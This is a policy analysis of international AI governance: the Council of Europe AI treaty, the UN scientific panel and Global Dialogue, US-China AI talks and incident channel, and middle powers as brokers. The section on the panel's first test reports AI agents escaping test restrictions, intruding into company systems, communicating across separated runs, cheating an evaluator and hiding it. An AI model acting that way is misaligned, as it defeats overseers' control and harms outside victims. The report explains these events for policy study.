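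Foreign ministers adopted the AI treaty in May 2024, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, and it opened for signature that September. Governments that join must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle. They must assess risks before and during use, keep records, and give people a way to complain if a system has seriously affected their rights. They must also consider whether to ban particular uses, though each government decides for itself. Members report on their progress within two years of joining and periodically after that. A conference of the parties discusses how the treaty is working and can make recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or send inspectors.

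The hardest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover companies. The news site Euractiv reported during the talks that the United States wanted it to cover only public bodies unless a government chose to go further, while the European Commission wanted companies included. Euractiv also reported that the United States had asked for a drafting group limited to governments because it did not want its positions made public. From early 2023, the civil-society delegates could comment on drafts but could not observe the negotiations.

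In the final text, the full duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a government must "address" the risks, either by applying the treaty's main chapters or by taking "other appropriate measures". The committee kept both the United States and the EU in the talks by letting each government largely set its own duty in this area, so that each could sign.

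The treaty also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, provided these comply with international law. This exception is harder to attribute to one government. The Council of Europe's 1949 Statute already excluded defence from its remit, and EU members, which treat national security as their own responsibility, had as much reason as Washington to want it.

### Signed by the United States, ratified by the EU

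The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 20 states and the EU as signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The United States and Britain signed on the first day. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, and Switzerland, the chair's own country, did not sign until March. Costa Rica, Mexico and Australia helped negotiate the treaty but have not signed it.

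Only the EU has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026, so it is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from countries outside the EU. If the EU's ratification counts towards the five, ratification by Norway, Switzerland, Britain and Japan would be enough to bring the treaty into force. Unlike the test-ban treaty, it can enter into force without ratification by any superpower.

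Ratification would change little for the companies that build frontier models. A developer in California might train a new model and test it internally for six months. It would not be acting for a public body, and the treaty also leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. If the developer supplies the model to an intelligence agency, the national-security exception may apply. If it sells the model to the public, the American government would have to address the risks only if it had ratified the treaty, and it could use whatever measures it thought appropriate.

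Companies in Europe already face stricter rules. When the EU ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply it to private companies through its existing AI Act. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's main chapters to companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The treaty may matter more to someone whom a welfare office has refused benefits on an algorithm's recommendation. The treaty doesn't limit computing power, require tests for dangerous capabilities, or set rules for when training must stop.

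The Council of Europe's AI treaty is a framework convention, like the 1992 climate convention, so its parties could negotiate stricter protocols later. But a protocol on frontier models would reopen the argument about how to cover companies, which the negotiators settled by letting each government choose.

### Spain, Costa Rica and a deliberately vague resolution

The UN's scientific panel on AI began as a recommendation from an advisory body to the secretary-general, António Guterres. In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised to create the panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They still had to agree on who would sit on the panel, who would choose the members and what governments could tell them to do. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on these questions as co-facilitators. Much like a chair, they consulted delegations and were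 responsible for the draft.

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the main dispute, over governments' influence on the UN's AI panel, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from technology companies, and many also wanted to protect it from the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and money.

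Spain and Costa Rica got agreement on the UN resolution partly by leaving details out. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the resolution, the secretary-general proposes the panel's 40 experts and the Assembly appoints them. Governments therefore have a say in who serves, but the resolution gives them no power to instruct the experts afterwards. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles and accepted a vague text out of expediency. The resolution doesn't set out how the panel should make its rules of procedure, whereas a plenary of governments decides such matters for the climate panel, the IPCC.

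The Compact had already promised a panel, so the co-facilitators' contribution was to find terms that both blocs could accept within a year. As with "enhanced cooperation" at Tunis in 2005, reaching agreement meant leaving the open questions for others to settle later.

### How the superpowers responded

Guterres proposed 40 people for the panel from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States strongly objected to the panel as an overreach of the UN's mandate and asked for a recorded vote. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China voted in favour. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote at all, according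 to the UN's record of the meeting.

China gives up little by offering its support. At the Geneva Dialogue in July, its ambassador, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, as reported in EIN Presswire's *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). He also defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. This definition appeals to governments that might buy Chinese models, and the panel's mandate doesn't require China to reveal anything about those models.

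No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so two middle powers were able to create a panel that the United States later opposed. The Assembly's resolutions don't oblige anyone to cooperate with it, but American and Chinese scientists both sit on it. This gives them a place to work together even while their governments disagree about whether the panel should exist.

Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They publish a yearly report and shorter briefs on urgent subjects, and they may discuss only non-military AI. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it can explain what a policy might do but does not recommend one.

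### Two days in Geneva

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel presented its preliminary report, which its members had written in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Participants called for inclusive governance and a move from abstract ethics to practical work.

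Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the main result as a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which the UN would link the many existing AI initiatives, help them share methods and leave regulation to others. The panel had counted more than 40 types of governance instrument worldwide, most of them voluntary and run by companies.

Costa Rica proposed something more specific, "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would adopt the same terms, comparable categories of risk, consistent documentation, incident reports that other countries can read, and ways of testing models in several languages. At present, if Kenya and Norway each recorded a serious failure of the same model, they might classify it so differently that nobody would connect the two reports. A common reporting form is a modest aim, but governments could agree on one without settling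 any dispute between the United States and China.

Chatham House accepts that the process can't impose binding limits on the United States or China. The United States is also building its own group, Pax Silica, which deals with the AI supply chain, and China is building the World AI Cooperation Organization.

### The panel's first test

Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped their restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September, the same day as the Finnish and Norwegian appeal.

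The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that AI agents communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

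Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said the incident combined three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a goal that conflicts with human intentions, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), first offers a simple explanation, that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and knowingly break safety instructions. It does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate when one might happen, but it says that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

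The panel produced this brief within about two months of the incident, while the IPCC takes six or seven years to complete a full assessment. But Oweke points out that the panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and the panel released this one as an unedited advance version.

The panel also had to rely on what others had disclosed, using evidence from the two companies, wider research and an investigation by METR. The incident was hard to keep quiet because it had an outside victim. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the panel might have had nothing to study. In response, Guterres encouraged experts from the leading companies and the government safety institutes to work with the panel, but he could not order them to.

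### Two scientific reports with one leading scientist

Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, the scientific report that came out of the Bletchley summit. About 100 experts contribute to it. Advisers nominated by governments comment on drafts, but the writers have the final say.

| | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly, 2025 | Bletchley summit, 2023 |
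| Subject | Benefits, risks and effects of all non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
| Who chooses the experts | Secretary-general proposes, Assembly appoints | Bengio chooses the writers, governments nominate advisers |
| Staff | UN digital technology office, with the ITU and UNESCO | Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Right to company information | None | None |
| American position | Voted against appointing the members | Supported the 2025 edition but, as Time reported, not the 2026 one |

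The UN panel is more independent of any single government than the Safety Report is. Britain pays for and houses the report's staff, and it wants AI companies to invest in Britain and let its institute test their models. A critic could suspect the British of softening an inconvenient finding, though this would be difficult because the writers control the text. The UN panel's press release says that the UN neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings. However, four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, which is a weakness.

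The Safety Report's staff may have better access to useful evidence. They work in an institute that has tested several frontier models before release, and they can talk to people who know where a company's published account lacks detail. But the report summarises public research, so working alongside the testers doesn't allow its staff to include confidential test results. Neither group can require a developer to hand over training records, internal test results or the model itself.

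Their warnings also don't oblige anyone to act. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) reports that at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Bengio said a main emerging risk was agents that run for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another. The OpenAI agents began to evade their restrictions about three months later.

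Because Bengio leads both projects, it is easier to avoid duplication. But a government that dislikes his well-known worries about advanced AI can dismiss both at once.

### Could they serve a later agreement?

A future AI agreement would need staff to organise meetings, collect declarations, check them and report breaches. The UN bodies could organise the meetings now. The Dialogue brings governments, companies and scientists together each year, and the digital technology office under Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, coordinates the panel's secretariat. The panel could also help negotiators agree on which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them.

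The panel is not equipped to check compliance. It has no inspectors, no laboratory for testing models and no agreed way to protect a company's secrets. It also has no equivalent of the IAEA's Board of Governors to which it could report a breach. Its limit to non-military AI would make checks especially difficult, because the same model can write software for a bank and help an army plan a cyberattack, and a government could avoid questions by calling the work military.

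The Assembly could widen the panel's mandate, but the panel would have a right to enter data centres only if the states concerned consented, most obviously through a treaty. Judging compliance might also make the panel worse at science. Governments left the experts alone partly because their findings have no legal consequences. If a finding could lead to sanctions, the United States and China would fight over every appointment, and companies would tell the members less. It would be safer to give inspections to a separate body and let the panel advise it on methods.

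Even the present secretariat is contested. Oweke writes that governments did not want Gill's office to do the job alone and preferred to draw on all the UN bodies with AI expertise. Chatham House wants the office to run the Dialogue of Dialogues too. Guterres's term ends in December 2026. His successor cannot abolish the Dialogue, because it rests on an Assembly resolution, but could give it less attention and money.

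The Council of Europe has experienced treaty staff and will have to support a conference of the parties if its convention takes effect. But its expertise is in human rights law, and China has no part in the convention. The Council would be better suited to overseeing rules on how governments use AI than an agreement between the superpowers about training it.

The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and the panel's next annual report will inform it, according to beSpacific's *UN*. The resolution asks governments to consult after that meeting and agree on priorities before they review the Global Digital Compact. Costa Rica's common incident form would be a practical subject for those consultations. The panel found that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. Governments could begin exchanging incident reports before they agree on how to respond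 to them, as the seismologists in Geneva exchanged data before there was a test ban.

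## Do the United States and China need a third party?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen between May and November 2026, and discussed AI without a mediator. If the two countries can settle the main terms themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they submitted matching drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, a broker may have little left to do.

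### What the two governments agreed

The Beijing summit in May produced very little on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods, and two joint boards for trade and investment, but doesn't mention AI. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful, saying the meeting had helped bring AI into a practical framework for strategic dialogue.

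US and Chinese officials discussed AI in September during trade consultations before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump was less keen, saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

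The two governments nonetheless announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. Each published a list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House list. The two closely match, except on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list uses "AI", and a Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing respected the American wording, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

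The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more. On 20 November, the day after the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account is more general, and reports of it mention no military promise. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

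| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Written down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | "Super Intelligence Dialogue", next exchange by November | "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November | By both |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed | By both |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" (September) | Agreed | Respects the American wording | As an agreement, only by Washington |
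| Humans in major military decisions (November) | Agreed, according to Bessent | General call for human control of AI | Not as a joint promise |

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a "peace declaration". Reports of it describe passages on nuclear risks, fuel supplies, UN reform and international courts, but none on AI. But Trump said he and Xi agreed that AI guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

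An earlier, narrower promise is better documented. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that when Xi and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in a statement and the official Chinese summary echoed it. Bessent's version covers much more military activity, but he did not define a "major" operation or say what the human must decide. A general could approve an attack, let software choose every target, and claim to have kept the promise.

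### Does the incident channel work yet?

The United States and China probably do not need a third party, but their own channel on AI may not be open yet. VOA noted that Bessent did not say in his 10 November speech about the AI dialogue whether the channel was operating, and neither government appears to have announced since then that it has opened. It is also unclear whether officials held a separate round of the dialogue in November or the two governments counted the Shenzhen summit as the next exchange.

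Trump and Xi chartered the joint trade board in May, and it first met, by video, on 13 November, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the AI channel also takes six months, it will open in about March 2027. It could take longer, because the board deals with tariffs, which both trade ministries already understood.

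The two governments have not published a definition of an AI incident or said who would answer a call. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash would count. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first need a domestic system that requires companies to report serious incidents to it. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and employ technical staff who could understand the report.

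Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital network in Chengdu. The company would first have to notice and report it. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but they report to a state office, which doesn't conduct foreign policy. Someone in Washington would then have to decide that the incident is serious enough to raise with China, and reach an official in Beijing with the authority to act.

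That official must also believe the message. Washington would have reason to call the attack an accident whether or not it was one. A direct line delivers that explanation quickly but doesn't make it more credible. Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

### The chip rules and the Miami summit

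Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The United States had already limited which chips Chinese companies could buy, and the new rules also cover chips they could rent in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected and that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

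Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. He may be right about accidents, which neither government wants. But Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that he also expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. A government that explains how it tests for a dangerous capability may reveal what its best models can do.

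The chip restrictions would also make verification harder. The most developed proposals for checking an AI agreement start by counting chips. Inspectors counting chips in Chinese data centres might find some that had reached China in breach of American rules, and the United States could use their findings to close the supply route. So China would have a reason to refuse the count even if it intended to comply with every limit on training.

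Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit, which Trump will host in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In November, the State Department announced that Xi would attend, but Beijing had not yet confirmed it (La Opinión's *EE.UU. anuncia visita de Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20* (2026)). About two weeks before the summit, Trump told Fox News that Xi was coming, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) lists the main themes as deregulation, energy security and new technologies. New technologies could include AI, but the reported preparations do not mention an AI agreement. With the truce about to expire, Trump and Xi may spend most of their time on chips and minerals.

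### What each government thinks of international AI bodies

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. He acknowledged that the technology had some bad elements and said "we have to be careful", but he objected to letting anyone outside the United States limit American companies.

At home he has relied on the companies' consent. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the Associated Press described as a promise to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, and no court can enforce it. Under a later agreement, the American government could still share the auditors' reports in exchange for similar information, without opening the companies to foreign inspectors.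 But China would have to trust auditors paid by the companies they audit.

China presents itself as a supporter of international institutions. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Chinese officials suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. Li warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology and experience, particularly with developing countries. Chinese diplomats have not fully explained how the organization would fit with the UN, which they also want at the centre of AI governance.

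The Chinese proposal is mostly about access to AI. It would help China sell or give its models to other countries, and nothing Li announced would let foreigners inspect a Chinese developer. The United States is unlikely to join an organisation based in Shanghai, for roughly the reasons that kept the IAEA out of both New York and Moscow. If the two governments ever want a joint institution, a third country will probably have to host it.

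### The case against a broker

Trump and Xi don't need a third party to bring them together. The Miami meeting would be their fifth since October 2025. Their officials agreed on the incident channel within weeks, while the UN took nearly a year to agree on terms for its scientific panel. The 2014 climate announcement suggests that the two countries can also make larger bargains alone.

Most frontier developers also answer to one of these two governments, and even MIRI's plan for an international halt begins with them.

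A third party would be especially unhelpful in an emergency because it would slow communication. Messages between the leaders took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis, so the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct teleprinter link in 1963. The cable passed through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, but both sides encrypted their messages, so the countries in between could not read them. An AI emergency would leave even less time to communicate, since an AI agent can attack many networks before diplomats can arrange an interpreter.

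Incident reports may also contain information that would help other attackers. A useful warning might explain how an agent got into a power company's network. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information, and that gets harder with each additional reader.

The most serious objection is that Washington may not want what a broker would offer. In September Trump told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the limited results of that summit might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve. He added that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both governments have a reason to keep competing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely"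 for the foreseeable future. Moravcsik made the same argument about the Cold War, and mediators have no good answer to it.

### The case for one

Direct contact can fail just when the two governments need it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined the call. China had also suspended several military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Refusing to talk was a way of showing anger, but a government that is refusing calls from Washington might still take a message from Singapore, because doing so would not look like a concession to the United States.

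The present arrangement depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office, and the Congress that convenes in January may press for stricter chip controls. The Biden administration held formal AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, yet in 2026 the White House announced that it had "established" a dialogue. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. A third party that keeps the records and convenes meetings on fixed dates could help that habit survive an election, although neither government would have to attend.

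Other countries are already involved. In 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. A channel between Washington and Beijing gives Australia no role, whether it is the first country to notice an incident or the victim of one. The new chip rules also reach data centres outside both countries. If the superpowers agreed to count chips, they would need the consent of the states where rented chips are located. Those governments would have more reason to cooperate with rules they had helped to write, as the states outside the IAEA's first drafting group insisted in the 1950s.

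Neither superpower would trust the other's inspectors. If an American laboratory reported that a Chinese model could help terrorists make a pathogen, Beijing would suspect an excuse for more export controls. Trump would probably see a similar Chinese report about an American model as another attempt to slow the United States down. A third country's laboratory could test both models and let engineers from each side repeat the tests. Both governments would have to hand over their models, which neither has offered to do, so for now the argument is stronger for shared test methods and incident investigations than for inspections.

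The same suspicion can make either country's proposals hard for the other to accept. At the September summit, Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other (Hindustan Times' *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'*). An American official could easily hear that as a request for chips. An American proposal for joint testing, made in the same week as new export rules, could look to Beijing like an attempt to find out how far behind China is. A mediator might present either idea without raising that suspicion, as France and Switzerland did with the IAEA's plutonium clause. The mediator would lose this advantage if one side thought it was speaking for the other.

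### The jobs the bilateral channel leaves open

A broker would therefore be a poor choice for the hotline itself but could be useful for some of the work around it.

| Unfinished job | Position in late 2026 | Past job it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Define an incident and a threshold for reporting it | No published definition | The Swedish-led seismologists' design for exchanging data before the test-ban talks |
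| Establish whether an incident was an accident | Each side can offer its own explanation | ElBaradei's checks of American claims about Iraq |
| Turn the military promise into a common text | One government's spoken account | The committee chairs' single text at the law of the sea talks |
| Check limits on training or chips | No limits agreed | The IAEA's inspections, though these never restrained the superpowers |
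| Bring in other affected states | No role for them in the channel | Dhanapala's consultations on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Keep talks alive when relations worsen | Depends largely on Trump and Xi | Gafoor's cyber group during the war in Ukraine |
| Carry messages if direct contact breaks down | No announced substitute | Algeria's work between the United States and Iran |

A third party is least useful for writing down the military promise. American and Chinese diplomats could quickly draft two sentences themselves, and their predecessors did so in 2024. If the leaders did agree in Shenzhen, the missing text suggests that one of them did not want to be held to the promise, or that they understood it differently. A chair working from a single draft could expose a difference in understanding, but couldn't make an unwilling leader commit. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council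 told VOA that the subject still lacks concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. A middle power could prepare those scenarios with officers from both countries, which would at least show what each military thinks "involved" means.

Defining an incident looks much more promising. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and Chan would focus on events that cause serious physical or economic harm. Neither approach requires a government to say who is ahead. A third country could write twenty hypothetical cases, such as an agent that enters a foreign bank but changes nothing, and ask American and Chinese officials separately which ones they would report. The cases on which they agreed would begin to define a threshold, and the two governments could then discuss the rest.

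Investigating an accident would be harder, because the investigators would need the company's records within days. OpenAI opened some of its records to METR after the attack on Hugging Face, but Beijing would have less reason to trust an American investigator if the victim were Chinese. The two governments could agree beforehand on a few foreign experts whom both would admit, and on what they may publish. The governments would have to choose the experts while relations were calm, because after an attack each would suspect the other's candidates.

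## Which middle powers have the trust and the leverage to broker an AI agreement?

On 22 September 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" and to help governments agree on one set of standards for frontier AI. He called the country "America's closest ally", according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). He also said that its AI Security Institute works closely with the United States and the leading companies, as Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* reports. Those ties might get him a hearing from Donald Trump, who had told the same assembly hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, but they are less likely to reassure Xi Jinping.

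Most other candidates have a similar problem. Middle powers that have something the superpowers need usually got it by working closely with American companies, while more neutral states tend to have less to offer.

### How concentrated the industry is

Five American cloud companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Brookings cites an estimate that private investment in AI in 2025 came to nearly 286 billion dollars in the United States and 12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out much of the money the state directs. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle may together spend more than 700 billion dollars on data centres and other capital projects in 2026. The EU hopes to raise about 30 billion euros of public and private money for its largest AI computing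 centres, roughly a twentieth as much.

No middle power can buy its way to equality with these companies, so a broker would have to use more specialised assets.

### What each asset could do in a negotiation

Britain's best asset is its testing institute. The American equivalent receives about 10 million dollars a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In a negotiation, Britain could write a common test, such as one for whether an AI agent can break out of a closed network, and let American and Chinese engineers run it on their own models, so neither side would have to hand over a model. But a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass, so Britain would have to keep part of the test secret. China would have to trust Britain not to show that part to American developers.

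The institute also needs permission to test American models. Brookings reports that in June 2026 a US export-control order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A similar order could stop a British test halfway through.

The countries that supply chipmakers hold the assets that are hardest to replace. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Zeiss in Germany makes the optics for those machines. Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment and materials. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data.

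These countries have mostly restricted sales to China, under American pressure. The Dutch government, for example, has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines there. In theory, these countries could slow AI development everywhere by withholding supplies more widely, but an embargo on American buyers would invite retaliation from the United States, which provides their AI processors, models and cloud services. Brookings advises them not to use their position as suppliers as a threat.

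The same suppliers could help a broker by keeping shipment records, so that inspectors could check data centres' declarations against figures that did not come from their owners. Suppose memory makers report shipping 40 million stacks for processors that use eight each. If data centres declare 4 million processors, those account for 32 million stacks, and the other 8 million would be enough for another million processors. Spare stock and faulty parts would explain some of the gap, and the count might miss memory made in China.

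The EU and India can offer access to large markets. Threatening to close them might persuade developers to accept an audit, but probably not to exercise restraint. A broker could instead offer to let any model that passed a common test go on sale in every participating country without separate national tests. Chinese developers might find this attractive because many governments distrust their products. However, the EU would have to accept results from testers it does not control.

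Norway, Canada, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates have energy and land for data centres. A host country can require a data centre's owner to meter its power use and admit inspectors. The host has little leverage while the company can still build elsewhere, but much more once the data centre is built. In May 2025, the Emirates and the United States agreed on a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use 5 gigawatts. But the campus needs American chips, and the United States could stop licensing their export if it disliked the Emirates' inspection rules.

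A neutral venue is easier to offer and to replace. The United States and China held tariff talks in Geneva in May 2025, but their leaders now visit each other's countries. A venue would matter more if an agreement created a permanent staff.

The value of a large diplomatic staff is easy to underestimate. France has about 250 embassies and other posts abroad, and it made good use of them before the 2015 climate conference. Norway or Singapore would have to concentrate on fewer capitals. In AI negotiations, diplomats would also need engineers who could tell them whether compliance with a proposed clause can be checked.

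### Why leverage and trust pull apart

Working with one superpower's companies gives a middle power knowledge and influence, but it also gives that superpower leverage over it. The Emirates' data centres depend on American export licences, and Britain's testers depend on American developers. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether either country would keep brokering if Washington told it to stop.

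The superpowers' rival groups could also limit a broker's freedom. The American group, Pax Silica, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan has joined both. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", but could not establish whether the department would send it. Brookings points out that the draft does not mention China by name, so it could also cover a project run by middle powers.

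Kydd's work on biased mediators suggests that how neutral a broker needs to be depends on the task. Britain could credibly tell Washington that a Chinese offer was serious, because it has little reason to exaggerate on Beijing's behalf. But Britain would be a poor choice to assure Beijing that an American model was safe.

### The candidates

| State | Main assets | Recent contact with Washington | Recent contact with Beijing | Assessment |
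|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Model testing, 2027 G20 presidency | Announced an AI defence partnership, September 2026 | Keir Starmer, then prime minister, met Xi in Beijing, January 2026 | Best tester, but too close to Washington to certify models alone |
| France | Diplomatic network, experience of chairing | US treasury secretary joined its AI talks, November 2026 | Macron met Xi in Beijing, December 2025 | Capable chair with a national AI company to protect |
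| Norway and Finland | September appeal, energy | Finland's president agreed an icebreaker deal with Trump, October 2025 | Finland's prime minister met Xi in Beijing, January 2026 | Good at gathering support, but both are NATO members with a published position |
| Switzerland | Venue, 2027 AI summit | Hosted US–Chinese tariff talks, May 2025 | Hosted the same talks | Best host, with little leverage |
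| Singapore | Technical skill, experience of chairing | Signed the Pax Silica declaration, December 2025 | Prime minister met Xi in Beijing, June 2025 | Best chair, if both sides want a deal |
| Canada | Researchers, energy | Carney reportedly accepted US leadership of an AI coalition, June 2026 | Carney met Xi in Beijing, January 2026 | Too exposed to American trade pressure |
| Japan | Chip equipment and materials, robotics | Signed a technology agreement with Trump, October 2025 | Prime minister met Xi, October 2025 | Useful for tracking chips, but a poor messenger to Beijing |
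| South Korea | Memory chips | Signed a technology agreement, October 2025 | President met Xi in Beijing, January 2026 | Useful for tracking chips, and vulnerable to both sides |
| India | Market, standing among developing countries | Joined Pax Silica, February 2026 | Modi met Xi in Tianjin, August 2025 | Could bring in other states, but has a border dispute with China |
| Brazil | Record in internet and climate talks, energy | Lula met Trump in Malaysia, October 2025 | Lula met Xi in Beijing, May 2025 | Good drafter with limited testing capacity |
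| United Arab Emirates | Money, energy, data centres | Agreed the Abu Dhabi campus, May 2025 | President met Xi in Beijing, May 2024 | Could pay for and house a testing site, if Washington licensed the chips |

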